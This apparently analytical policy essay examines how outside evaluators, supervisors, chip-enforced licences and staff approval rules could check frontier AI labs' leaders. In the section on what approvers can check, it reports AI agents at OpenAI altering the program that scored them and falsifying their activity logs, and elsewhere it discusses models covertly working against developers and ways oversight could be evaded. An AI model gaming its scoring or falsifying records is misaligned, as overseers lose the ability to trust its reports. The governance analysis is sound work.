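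Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague. It withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and its models' architecture. It worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally share these details when the stakes justify it.

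METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

These terms are better than evaluators had reason to expect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that as late as 5 October both labs were seeking strict editorial control, although Amodei had promised evaluators that they could publish key findings without it. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all its discussions. It still reserves the right to approve reports from firms new to the work.

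Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

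On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. Under these conditions, no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator's payment should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

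### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, on much narrower terms. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes them:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It had proposed a broader survey.
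- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a central purpose of the evaluators Amodei described. This omission is serious for any approval rule, because an outsider who did check could find a training run that nobody had approved.

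The assessors also depend on OpenAI for much of what they can learn from its staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they can't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company approves in advance which employees they may talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

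OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. But its staff may be reluctant to use even the approved channels. In October it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Even if the dismissals were justified, they give an employee who knows about an improper request less reason to believe that reporting it to an assessor is safe.

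### The White House accord and state audits

Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The voluntary accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and also covers a board committee. CNBC said it was still unclear who would pay the auditors, what access they would have and to whom they would report. Like OpenAI's safety committee, a board committee may have power over executives but depend on them for information.

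The accord may even have lowered the standard for OpenAI. The company said its November agreements fulfilled its commitments under the accord and, as thezvi observes, did not mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. The agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall well short of that promise.

State law can keep an auditor in place after a lab's leaders have lost interest. Illinois SB 315 requires audits, so a company could not end them by letting a contract expire. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors, which could help exclude dishonest ones but would not require a lab to hire anyone. SB 813, introduced in California the same year, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Such a certifier would have more influence than an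 auditor, because a lab that was refused a certificate would not get that protection. But the lab could accept the legal risk and release its model anyway.

Federal law could override state law. In October, critics attacked a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that one critic, Nathan Calvin, argued the bill also set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. A month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a federal law, including embedded evaluators, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes these as a minimum and opposes broad pre-emption of state law. Such a law could stop a lab from removing its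 evaluators, but they would become approvers only if the law also required their consent.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that Amodei's plan lacks the features that make bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with only a desk and the right to publish has none of these powers.

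They propose an independent team inside each frontier lab, with the access of an employee and the authority to halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of compute
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated test environment

A concern about one of these actions would go to a named senior person at the lab, then to its board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop an action would not report to the chief executive, and the lab could not dismiss that person. All participating labs would pay the supervisors through a pooled fund run by the independent body. No contributor could provide more than 20% of that body's money, so it would need at least five contributors. Since few companies train frontier models, Rosenbacke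 and colleagues would also collect money from large investors.

One proposed test of independence comes from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could kill astronauts. A lab's supervisor would likewise need technical, managerial and financial independence. A proposed quick test is to ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. By this test, Accenture's team at Anthropic is not financially independent. METR's team is, but it is there at Anthropic's invitation.

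A supervisor with the power to order a stop needs rules for using it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the contract to state what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. A supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and the lab would have the right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to publish their name and reason. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, because the power to order a stop is of little value if nobody uses it. The Swiss financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

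The independent body would need more technical staff and more authority than the proposed outline of its duties gives it. Under this plan, the body would be the last step in a dispute and would decide whether to extend an emergency stop. The outline describes five to seven members who judge whether labs have given clear public answers about who controls their decisions. They would not inspect models or have any power to stop a lab.

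Like OpenAI's safety committee, the supervisor has the power to intervene, but a run goes ahead if the supervisor says nothing. A supervisor with employee access is much more likely than a part-time director to notice a run in time, but a leader could still hide one or describe it misleadingly. The plan would become multi-party authorization if every listed action stayed blocked until the supervisor signed.

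Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to proposing an outside keyholder in a remark about irreversible decisions. They argue that when an AI system acts faster than people can respond, letting it run gives away control, and that people should make irreversible decisions "with two keys" or not at all. They have in mind the two officers who launch a missile, but do not specify who would hold the second key at a lab. The outside supervisor is the obvious candidate, because giving the key to a subordinate of the chief executive would repeat the weakness of the nuclear rule.

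The first step in the plan is for a lab to publish a map of who holds each power, who can override them, and who must be told about an override. This step requires no agreement with anyone. The power to stop would come later, first through a contract and eventually through law.

Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the contract would be weakest in the cases that matter most. A lab facing a stop on a decision worth years of work could withdraw, restructure itself or move the work to another country. If breaking the contract would cost a lab $1 billion in penalties and lost business, it would probably accept a stop that cost it $100 million, but a stop that cost it $10 billion would give its leaders a strong financial reason to break the contract. Investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers could make breaking it more expensive by requiring supervision as a condition of doing business.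 That would restrain a lab that needed their help, but only a law could restrain one that was determined to go ahead anyway.

They also concede that supervisors would depend on the lab for access and expertise, and that the people able to do the work have often worked for a lab or will do so later. The plan assumes that someone has the technical means to stop the system. They illustrate it with fifty older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervision, but don't offer these as evidence that such safeguards would work for AI. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

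### Removing leaders' private routes

A supervisor can't stop what a lab's leaders do in secret, so Forethought wants labs' security to hold even against senior executives, who might otherwise obtain a model without safeguards or secretly train one to be loyal to them. One option is to allow access to a model without safeguards only through a system that logs and monitors its use. Another is to require several people to approve access. Different human teams should also control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, so that an executive would need accomplices in more than one team.

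Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and storing copies of the fingerprint in several places. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and changing the weights changes the code. An outside body could hold a copy without having the model, so checking fingerprints would reveal tampering with little risk of a leak. This would work only if someone recorded a new fingerprint after every authorised change. Otherwise a secret alteration would look the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

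Sharing a model's capabilities with several independent groups would weaken leaders' advantage in another way. If only a few executives can use the lab's best AI system for research, others may be unable to find a secret loyalty that the system has built into the next model. Forethought therefore proposes giving employees and auditors access to the systems that do AI research. It would share strategic abilities widely but restrict military ones, which several government bodies would oversee. It also suggests contracts that let a government and a lab each veto particularly dangerous projects.

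Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. But a lab cannot remove government oversight by itself, and leaders would find it harder to justify abandoning a measure that already worked well and cost little. Leaders may also never consider misusing a model if no easy opportunity arises. This last argument is plausible for a leader tempted by circumstances, but weaker for one who has planned the misuse.

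*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes opening labs' internal models to their rivals' safety teams, and possibly to investigators such as METR. A rival has the necessary expertise and no wish to protect the lab's reputation. But it would also have a commercial reason to exaggerate problems or copy what it saw, so it would be more useful for giving warnings than for holding a veto.

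In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple proposed giving outsiders a stronger role. State or international inspectors would watch every training run above a compute threshold and could pause one at any time if they saw evidence that the model was becoming dangerous. The lab could appeal. Runs above a higher threshold would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board found the safety measures convincing and every participating government's representative agreed.

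His inspectors could have no past or present conflict of interest with the organisation they inspected. If a past job there counted as a conflict, this rule would exclude a lab's former employees, who know its systems best. He would also count all the compute used to develop a model, including the compute for earlier models it was built on and for models that produced its training data, so that a lab could not avoid review by splitting a training run into smaller ones.

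### Licences that chips check

Even if a contract or law forbids a lab to start a run without permission, the lab still has the chips to do it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne, Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes chips that would refuse to perform a large computation without a valid licence. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor that controlled everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip.

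The proposal requires k of n authorised parties to sign any change to the secure processor's built-in software, or firmware. A group could use the same method to issue licences:

1. The lab asks to run a computation, stating its size, the chips it will use, its purpose and how long it will take.
2. Each member of the group reviews the request and, if satisfied, signs a licence with a separate key. (The members could also hold shares of a single key and compute one signature jointly.)
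3. The secure processors check that the licence has k valid signatures and has not expired.
4. The chips run the computation up to the permitted size.
5. When the licence expires, the chips stop unless the group has signed a new one.

Suppose the group consists of the lab, an independent supervisor, a national regulator, a regulator from an allied country and a university. If a licence needs three signatures, the lab must persuade two outsiders, and any three outsiders could block it by refusing to sign. If it needs four, the lab must persuade three outsiders, and any two could block it. Short licences would also let the group respond to new evidence, because members could stop a run by withholding enough signatures at the next renewal.

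Changing the firmware should require at least as many signatures as issuing a licence, because a group that can change the firmware can remove the licence requirement altogether. The lab's leaders should not be able to meet either threshold by themselves.

Nobody had built chips like this when Petrie and colleagues published their interim report in August 2024. A team was working on a prototype made from standard parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected development to take several years. They were unsure how well the chips could resist tampering by a government without becoming too slow or expensive. Chips sold before development was finished would have no secure processor, so a lab with enough of them could ignore the licences until those chips became obsolete.

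The chips would also enforce limits on the size of a training run far more easily than safety requirements. They could verify that a run had a licence for 10²⁶ operations, but the people signing would still have to judge whether its training environments were dangerous.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | What they can report | Whether they can stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal information | Findings, with narrow redactions | No |
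| Apollo at OpenAI | Evidence on four agreed claims | Two reports, with redactions | No |
| Auditor under the White House accord | For each company to settle | For each company to settle | No |
| Proposed supervisor | What an employee can see | Concerns to the board and an independent body | Yes, if it is on the list |
| Dalrymple's inspectors | Runs above a threshold | Evidence of danger | Yes, subject to appeal |
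| Holders of a licensing key | What the request must contain | Depends on their rules | Yes, with enough refusals |

### Leaks and delay

The labs' most immediate objection is that outsiders could take their secrets to a competitor. Reuters reports that the labs have discussed banning embedded evaluators from working at two labs at once and having employees observe them at work. The ban seems reasonable, but observers would do more damage, because an engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator about a chief executive's improper request while another employee is listening.

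Outsiders can judge some requests without seeing the lab's most valuable secrets. For example, an approver can check whether a training environment has a route to the internet without knowing the model's architecture. But approvers who see only what the lab selects would be as poorly informed as missile crews. METR's terms at Anthropic are a sensible compromise. Its team has broad access but doesn't share its work with METR's other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

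Review also takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with the checks that must be complete before the next major step. This would help show whether a reviewer was slow or the lab left too little time. It would also make delays more predictable, since a lab could begin the checks during training. Treating silence as consent after, say, 14 days would be a poor way to speed up review, because the lab could benefit from sending approvers too much to read. Passing the request to an alternate whom the lab did not choose would be safer.

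Without an agreed standard, an outsider could delay a run indefinitely or approve anything. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a risk limit enforced by independent assessors, such as less than 1% existential risk per month. A lab that stayed just under that limit all year would still run a total risk of about 11%, and assessors have no reliable way to tell 1% from 3%. The project warns that such a system would take longer to prepare and might be difficult to run competently. For now, approvers would probably do better with narrower requirements, such as evidence that staff can shut down every agent in a run.

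### Capture

Outside approvers may gradually come to serve the lab they are meant to check. Evaluators depend on companies to give them access voluntarily, and one interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said "you have to stay on their good side". The labs also choose the evaluators and can offer them other opportunities. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its four assessors, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

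Fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at the lab would reduce this pressure. A pooled fund would stop one lab from punishing a supervisor by withholding money. But if every contributing lab wanted fewer stops, the supervisors at all of them could become more lenient together, which would be another form of correlated failure. Contributions from governments or investors would help, if those contributors did not also profit from faster development.

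### A state that misuses its key

A government is the outsider best able to enforce a refusal, but it may want the most powerful models for itself. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that governments will use frontier AI for military, intelligence, surveillance and police work, where existing checks are weak. AI could also replace soldiers who might refuse unlawful orders, as several South Korean commanders did during a 2024 constitutional crisis. In *Send them in*, Leicht supports a government role in securing evaluators' access to labs, but warns that giving national security agencies too large a role would concentrate power far from democratic oversight.

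A state with a veto over training runs could refuse every lab except one that agreed to serve it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a state with one key could neither approve nor block a run alone. This protection requires the holders to be independent of each other in practice. If a national regulator, a university and a supervisor were all in the same country, its government might be able to compel all three to sign, which would be enough to approve a run. Placing some holders abroad would help, and so would giving one key to a body that answered to the legislature or the courts.

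Petrie and colleagues also describe a protection against a group that uses firmware updates to impose ever stricter rules. The chips' owner could always return to a permanently approved basic version of the firmware, which might limit only how many chips can work together. A state could then block a lab's largest runs but not shut down all its computing.

### Rivals who are not bound

A lab that accepts an outside approver may fall behind one that doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the approver's power to stop a lab take effect only after a set number of labs have signed, as many treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. Each lab could then promise to accept an approver without having to go first. But if the required number was high, a lab that opposed the arrangement could block it by refusing to sign, while a low number would leave strong competitors outside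 it.

A national law would bind unwilling labs as well. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* argues that rules for American companies alone would help, because the race is mainly among them. It accepts that Chinese labs could keep automating their research while the United States lost some of its lead. Licences enforced by chips might eventually cover labs in several countries, since Petrie and colleagues designed the chips for agreements between governments that do not trust one another, but they would cover only labs that used those chips.

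How much ground a lab loses to its rivals also depends on how often its approvers refuse. If they finish their checks while the lab prepares a run and then approve it, the lab loses very little time. The competitive argument against outside approval is strongest when approvers block a valuable run for a long time, which is also when the lab's leaders have the most reason to withdraw from a voluntary contract.

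## Whether the staff left after automation could refuse

Employees of AI labs have had power over the people who run them. They used it most forcefully in November 2023, to bring back the chief executive OpenAI's directors had dismissed. The staff left after automation would have much less power, because the lab would no longer need their labour. An approval rule could give a few of them a veto instead, but it would achieve little if leaders could replace anyone who refused.

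### The OpenAI staff letter of 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors who still supported the dismissal reversed it and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came. Fortune (2023) reports that the chief executive of the software company Salesforce offered to match their pay, and that OpenAI could not withstand losing so many staff. Altman was back by late Tuesday night, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

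The directors were the only people with the legal power to dismiss Altman, and 97% of the staff helped force them to back down. The staff may have had good reasons. They complained in their letter that the way the directors acted had "undermined our mission and company", and someone can believe that without being willing to approve whatever Altman asks. Still, the episode weakens the case for expecting employees to restrain leadership.

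Many of the employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that Altman's dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the sale would go ahead after he came back. Some staff were reluctant to move to Microsoft, partly because they expected to lose money. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) suggests that the threat to leave was partly a bluff, though the directors had no safe way to test it.

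Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later gave two explanations for the letter. According to Gizmodo, she thought that the share sale mattered to employees and that they were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner was hardly neutral, but fear and money would both have pushed people to sign, so the number of signatures cannot show how many employees would have backed Altman in a secret ballot.

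People also decide what to do by watching each other. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, described an extreme case to Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Someone planning a military coup gathers the senior officers, announces that they have all agreed to it, and waits. When nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others must support the coup, even if most of them privately oppose it. OpenAI's employees faced nothing so dangerous, but an employee who saw hundreds of colleagues sign on Monday morning had a reason to sign apart from the merits.

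### What it cost to leave and criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Willison (2024) quotes the Vox report that disclosed the terms. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which is equity they had earned as part of their pay by working there for a set time. It was probably worth millions of dollars.

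Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. The company then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also apologised and removed the clause from its standard paperwork, CNBC reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI released a majority of past employees from the restriction. The company kept it where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

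The clause could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it. Employees could not have known that OpenAI would not enforce it, and few people would risk losing several million dollars by speaking out.

The following month, current and former employees of several AI companies published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". AI for Less Suffering lists its four requests: no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, an anonymous way to report concerns, a culture that tolerates open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed. These would help someone who wants to warn others, but none deals with an employee who refuses to approve something.

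### The letter and the resignation of 2026

Lab employees were more outspoken by 2026. In July, more than 1,100 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi roughly estimates from LinkedIn staff numbers that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed by that evening. The signatories warned that AI progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

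Signing the statement took little defiance. It did not ask any lab to slow down, and Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Dario Amodei signed it himself. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous on launch day, when *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list. Some may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers, but if almost a quarter of signatories hid their names on a statement their leaders supported, more would probably want to hide a refusal.

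Jacob Coxon, one of the named signatories, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's value, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023 without reaching nearly as many readers.

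Coxon gave up money to speak, which most of the 2023 signatories did not have to do. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that he feared it would cut corners later under competitive pressure. He was objecting to the industry's direction, not refusing a particular request. Resigning can even be counterproductive for an approver, because the chief executive may fill the vacancy with someone more agreeable. An approval rule should therefore count a resignation as a refusal of any request still pending.

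Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its safety methods work, publicly agreed with Coxon, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports, but kept his job. He also said that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Similarly, an approver has to disagree and stay. Hubinger's case suggests that this was possible at Anthropic in 2026, at least for a senior person whose opinion did not stop the company from doing anything.

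### What the law protects

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, so an approver who refuses needs a specific protection. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, offers two. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

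These laws give little protection to an approver who refuses a lawful training run because they think it is unwise. The Labor Code protects a refusal only when going ahead would be illegal, and the 2026 act is mainly about reporting. An approver who refused and also reported the danger would have some protection, but they would need reasonable grounds for believing that the danger was serious.

A lab could extend the protection by writing its approval rule into the safety framework that the act requires large developers to publish and follow. Starting a run without the required approvals would then arguably break state law, so an engineer who refused to start it would have a much stronger claim. An approver would gain less, because the chief executive could dismiss them and appoint someone who agreed to the run. The lab would still have followed its framework unless the framework also restricted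 dismissals.

Courts are also slow. A dismissed approver might win compensation or reinstatement after a year or more, by which time the lab would have finished the training run.

### A lab with 50 people left

Suppose a lab has automated most of its work and has 50 employees left besides its leadership. Some of them are approvers for training runs, deployments and access to the weights. The chief executive makes an improper request, such as training a model with a hidden loyalty to him, and each employee has a 0.2 probability of refusing. That number is illustrative, since nobody has measured how often lab staff refuse such requests.

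Suppose each approver independently has an 80% chance of consenting to a request. If three fixed approvers each have a veto, all three consent 51% of the time (0.8³), so the panel blocks the request 49% of the time. A 3-of-5 rule is a far weaker check despite having more approvers, because at least three of the five must refuse before the request is blocked, which happens only 6% of the time.

If leaders can replace anyone who refuses, even the vetoes are nearly worthless. They need three consents, and each person they ask consents with probability 0.8, so on average they ask 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 people and replace fewer than one per request. Even if each person had a 90% chance of refusing, leaders who could ask all 50 staff would find three willing people about 89% of the time. But they would have to ask nearly 30 people on average, and one of them might tell a journalist or a regulator.

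All these figures assume that people decide independently. The last column below instead assumes that everyone refuses together 20% of the time and everyone consents the rest of the time.

| Rule | Blocked if 20% refuse independently | Blocked if 50% refuse independently | Blocked if everyone decides alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed approvers, each with a veto | 49% | 88% | 20% |
| Any three of five fixed approvers | 6% | 50% | 20% |
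| Three approvals, and leaders may replace refusers | Almost never | Almost never | 20% |

If approvers all decide alike, a panel in which each has a veto is weaker, because the second and third approvers add nothing to the first. The other two rules become stronger, because replacing someone who refuses is pointless if the next person will refuse too. OpenAI's staff had this kind of solidarity in 2023. A chief executive could try to prevent it by asking people one at a time and telling each to keep the request confidential.

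An approval rule has an advantage over a protest. Davidson told Filan that a small group can seize power if everyone else stays passive. But when an action needs consent, passivity hinders it, because an approver who is too frightened to do anything hasn't approved it. The advantage disappears if the rule lets leaders treat silence as absence and appoint a substitute.

### Who keeps a job and who gets paid

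The 50 people who remain would not be a random sample of the original workforce. Suppose the lab once had 1,000 employees, of whom 200 would have refused the request. Leaders who could recognise those 200 could fill all 50 remaining jobs from the other 800. Even if they didn't intend this, keeping the people they found easiest to work with would probably bring the refusal rate below 20%. They could also dismiss people with little harm to the lab, since AI systems would hold most of the knowledge that OpenAI stood to lose in 2023, when most of its staff threatened to leave.

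Equity gives approvers a reason to consent even when nobody threatens them. Suppose the lab is worth $1 trillion and an approver owns 0.01% of it, or $100 million. If a training run is expected to raise the lab's value by 5%, refusing it would cost the approver $5 million. The approver may believe the run is safe, but it is hard to judge that fairly with $5 million at stake. An approver who was dismissed for refusing would also lose any unvested equity.

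Approvers can refuse most easily when they have a lot of money that no longer depends on the lab, and it is hardest for them when nearly all their money still does.

### What an approver can check

An approver can refuse an improper request only after recognising it as improper. If all three approvers relied on the same summary and so recognised the same half of improper requests, the panel with vetoes would block about 24% of them instead of 49%.

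At an automated lab, AI systems would probably write that summary, and they might also have designed the run and tested the resulting model. The records behind the summary may be no more reliable. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an agent should never record its own actions, and that the system watching it should record them. This is sound advice if the two systems do not run on the same model and fail in the same way.

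An approver with a separate record could read a sample of it. Suppose a summary covers 1,000 transcripts of a model's behaviour, and ten of them contradict it. An approver who reads 50 chosen at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the approver would have to read about 260, which would take more than eight hours at two minutes each. The approver must also choose the sample, since a deceptive system could supply 50 harmless transcripts.

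Some checks need much less reading. An approver could choose one important test and have it repeated on a computer that the research systems cannot reach. The approver could also compare digital fingerprints of the weights to confirm that the model tested is the one the lab plans to use. An AI system from another company could look for gaps in the summary, although the lab would have to trust that company with its secrets. None of these checks would show why the chief executive wanted the model, so the approver would still have to ask him and then ask someone else whether his answer is true.

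### How many requests people can read

Approvers can do these checks only if there are few requests. Suppose the lab's AI systems make 200 requests a day and each takes ten minutes to review. Even if each request needed only one approval, six approvers sharing the work equally would each spend more than five and a half hours a day on it. If each needed two, they would each spend more than 11 hours. Requiring three would take 100 hours a day in total, which is full-time work for a quarter of the 50 employees.

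Ten minutes is barely enough to read a summary, yet having one person spend that long on each of 200 daily requests would take about 167 hours over five days. If the rule covered only two major decisions a week, each of three approvers could spend two full eight-hour days on each decision, for a total of 96 hours.

An automated lab would therefore have to let most actions proceed under standing permissions. For example, a person might approve in advance all experiments below a certain size that have no internet access. Granting that permission would matter more than approving any single experiment. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that every agent have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. Expiry dates would require a person to review old permissions, but renewals would become routine too if the lab issued hundreds of permissions.

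### The case for a few senior approvers

A small staff might still be a better check than a large one. In a company of 5,000, each employee can assume that someone else will object, and few know enough to object with confidence. If the lab publicly named three senior people as its approvers, none of them could assume this. Their reputations would depend on what they approved, and the lab would attract attention if it fired one of them soon after they refused.

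If senior approvers each independently refused half of all improper requests, three with vetoes would block 88%. If they refused only 20%, the lab would need ten of them to do as well. Finding three people who are willing to refuse is worth more than adding seven who usually consent, and it causes fewer delays.

If the remaining staff are hard to replace because of their expertise, automation will gradually make them replaceable, whereas a rule that stops the chief executive from dismissing them can protect them for as long as it is in force. Seniority alone is not enough to ensure that someone can resist pressure. Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a director when he helped dismiss Altman. According to The Irish Times, employees pressed him over the weekend to change his mind, and by Monday he had apologised and signed the staff letter.

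Public naming can also distort an approver's judgment. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who are too exposed will choose whatever decision is easiest to defend. That might mean refusing a sensible run at a lab under public scrutiny, or consenting to a dangerous one at a lab whose investors are threatening to sue over delays. The researchers propose that any later review should judge how someone reached a decision rather than how it turned out, including whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing.

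They would also publish who made each decision but tell only an outside supervisor who challenged it. A lab could apply the same idea to a panel with vetoes by having the approvers vote secretly and announcing only whether the request passed. If it failed, the chief executive would know that at least one of the three approvers had refused, but not which one. He might guess, or dismiss all three, which would be harder to explain than dismissing one.

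### Terms, lotteries, pay and protection

Fixed terms would be the most direct protection against dismissal. An approver might serve three years, with removal only for serious misconduct and only by a body outside the lab. The term should not be renewable, because an approver who hoped for a second term would want to please whoever granted it. If one of the three terms ended each year, a chief executive would need about three years to replace the whole panel. But an approver who goes back to an ordinary job at the lab will again depend on the chief executive, and will know this while still on the panel. A guaranteed payment on leaving would reduce that problem.

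Random selection would stop leaders from choosing compliant approvers for a particular request. Suppose ten of the 50 employees would certainly refuse it and the other 40 would consent. Leaders who chose the panel could avoid all ten, whereas a random panel of three would include at least one of them 49.6% of the time. The draw would have to be final and come from outside the lab's systems. If leaders could withdraw a refused request and submit it to a new panel, they would get approval within three attempts about 88% of the time.

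A lottery also selects people regardless of competence. Perhaps only 12 of the 50 could judge a training run, and limiting the lottery to them would leave a small pool that leaders could get to know well. A random draw also would not help if leaders had already removed everyone likely to refuse.

Outside pay would protect an approver's salary, but the approver in the earlier example would still lose $5 million by refusing. To prevent that, the lab would have to buy the approver's equity at a fixed price before the term began. The cost would be small for a company that spends billions on training, though some of the best candidates might decline the role if they expected the shares to rise. Colleagues may also come to see an approver paid from outside as an outsider and tell them less.

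A rule protecting refusal could resemble the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which Rosenbacke and colleagues use as a model. Any worker may pull the cord to stop the line without being punished. A lab could promise not to dismiss, demote or move an approver for two years after a refusal unless an outside body agreed, and to vest all of the approver's equity at once if it broke the promise. Leaders could still punish approvers in smaller ways that are hard to prove, such as leaving them out of meetings or giving their projects less computing power.

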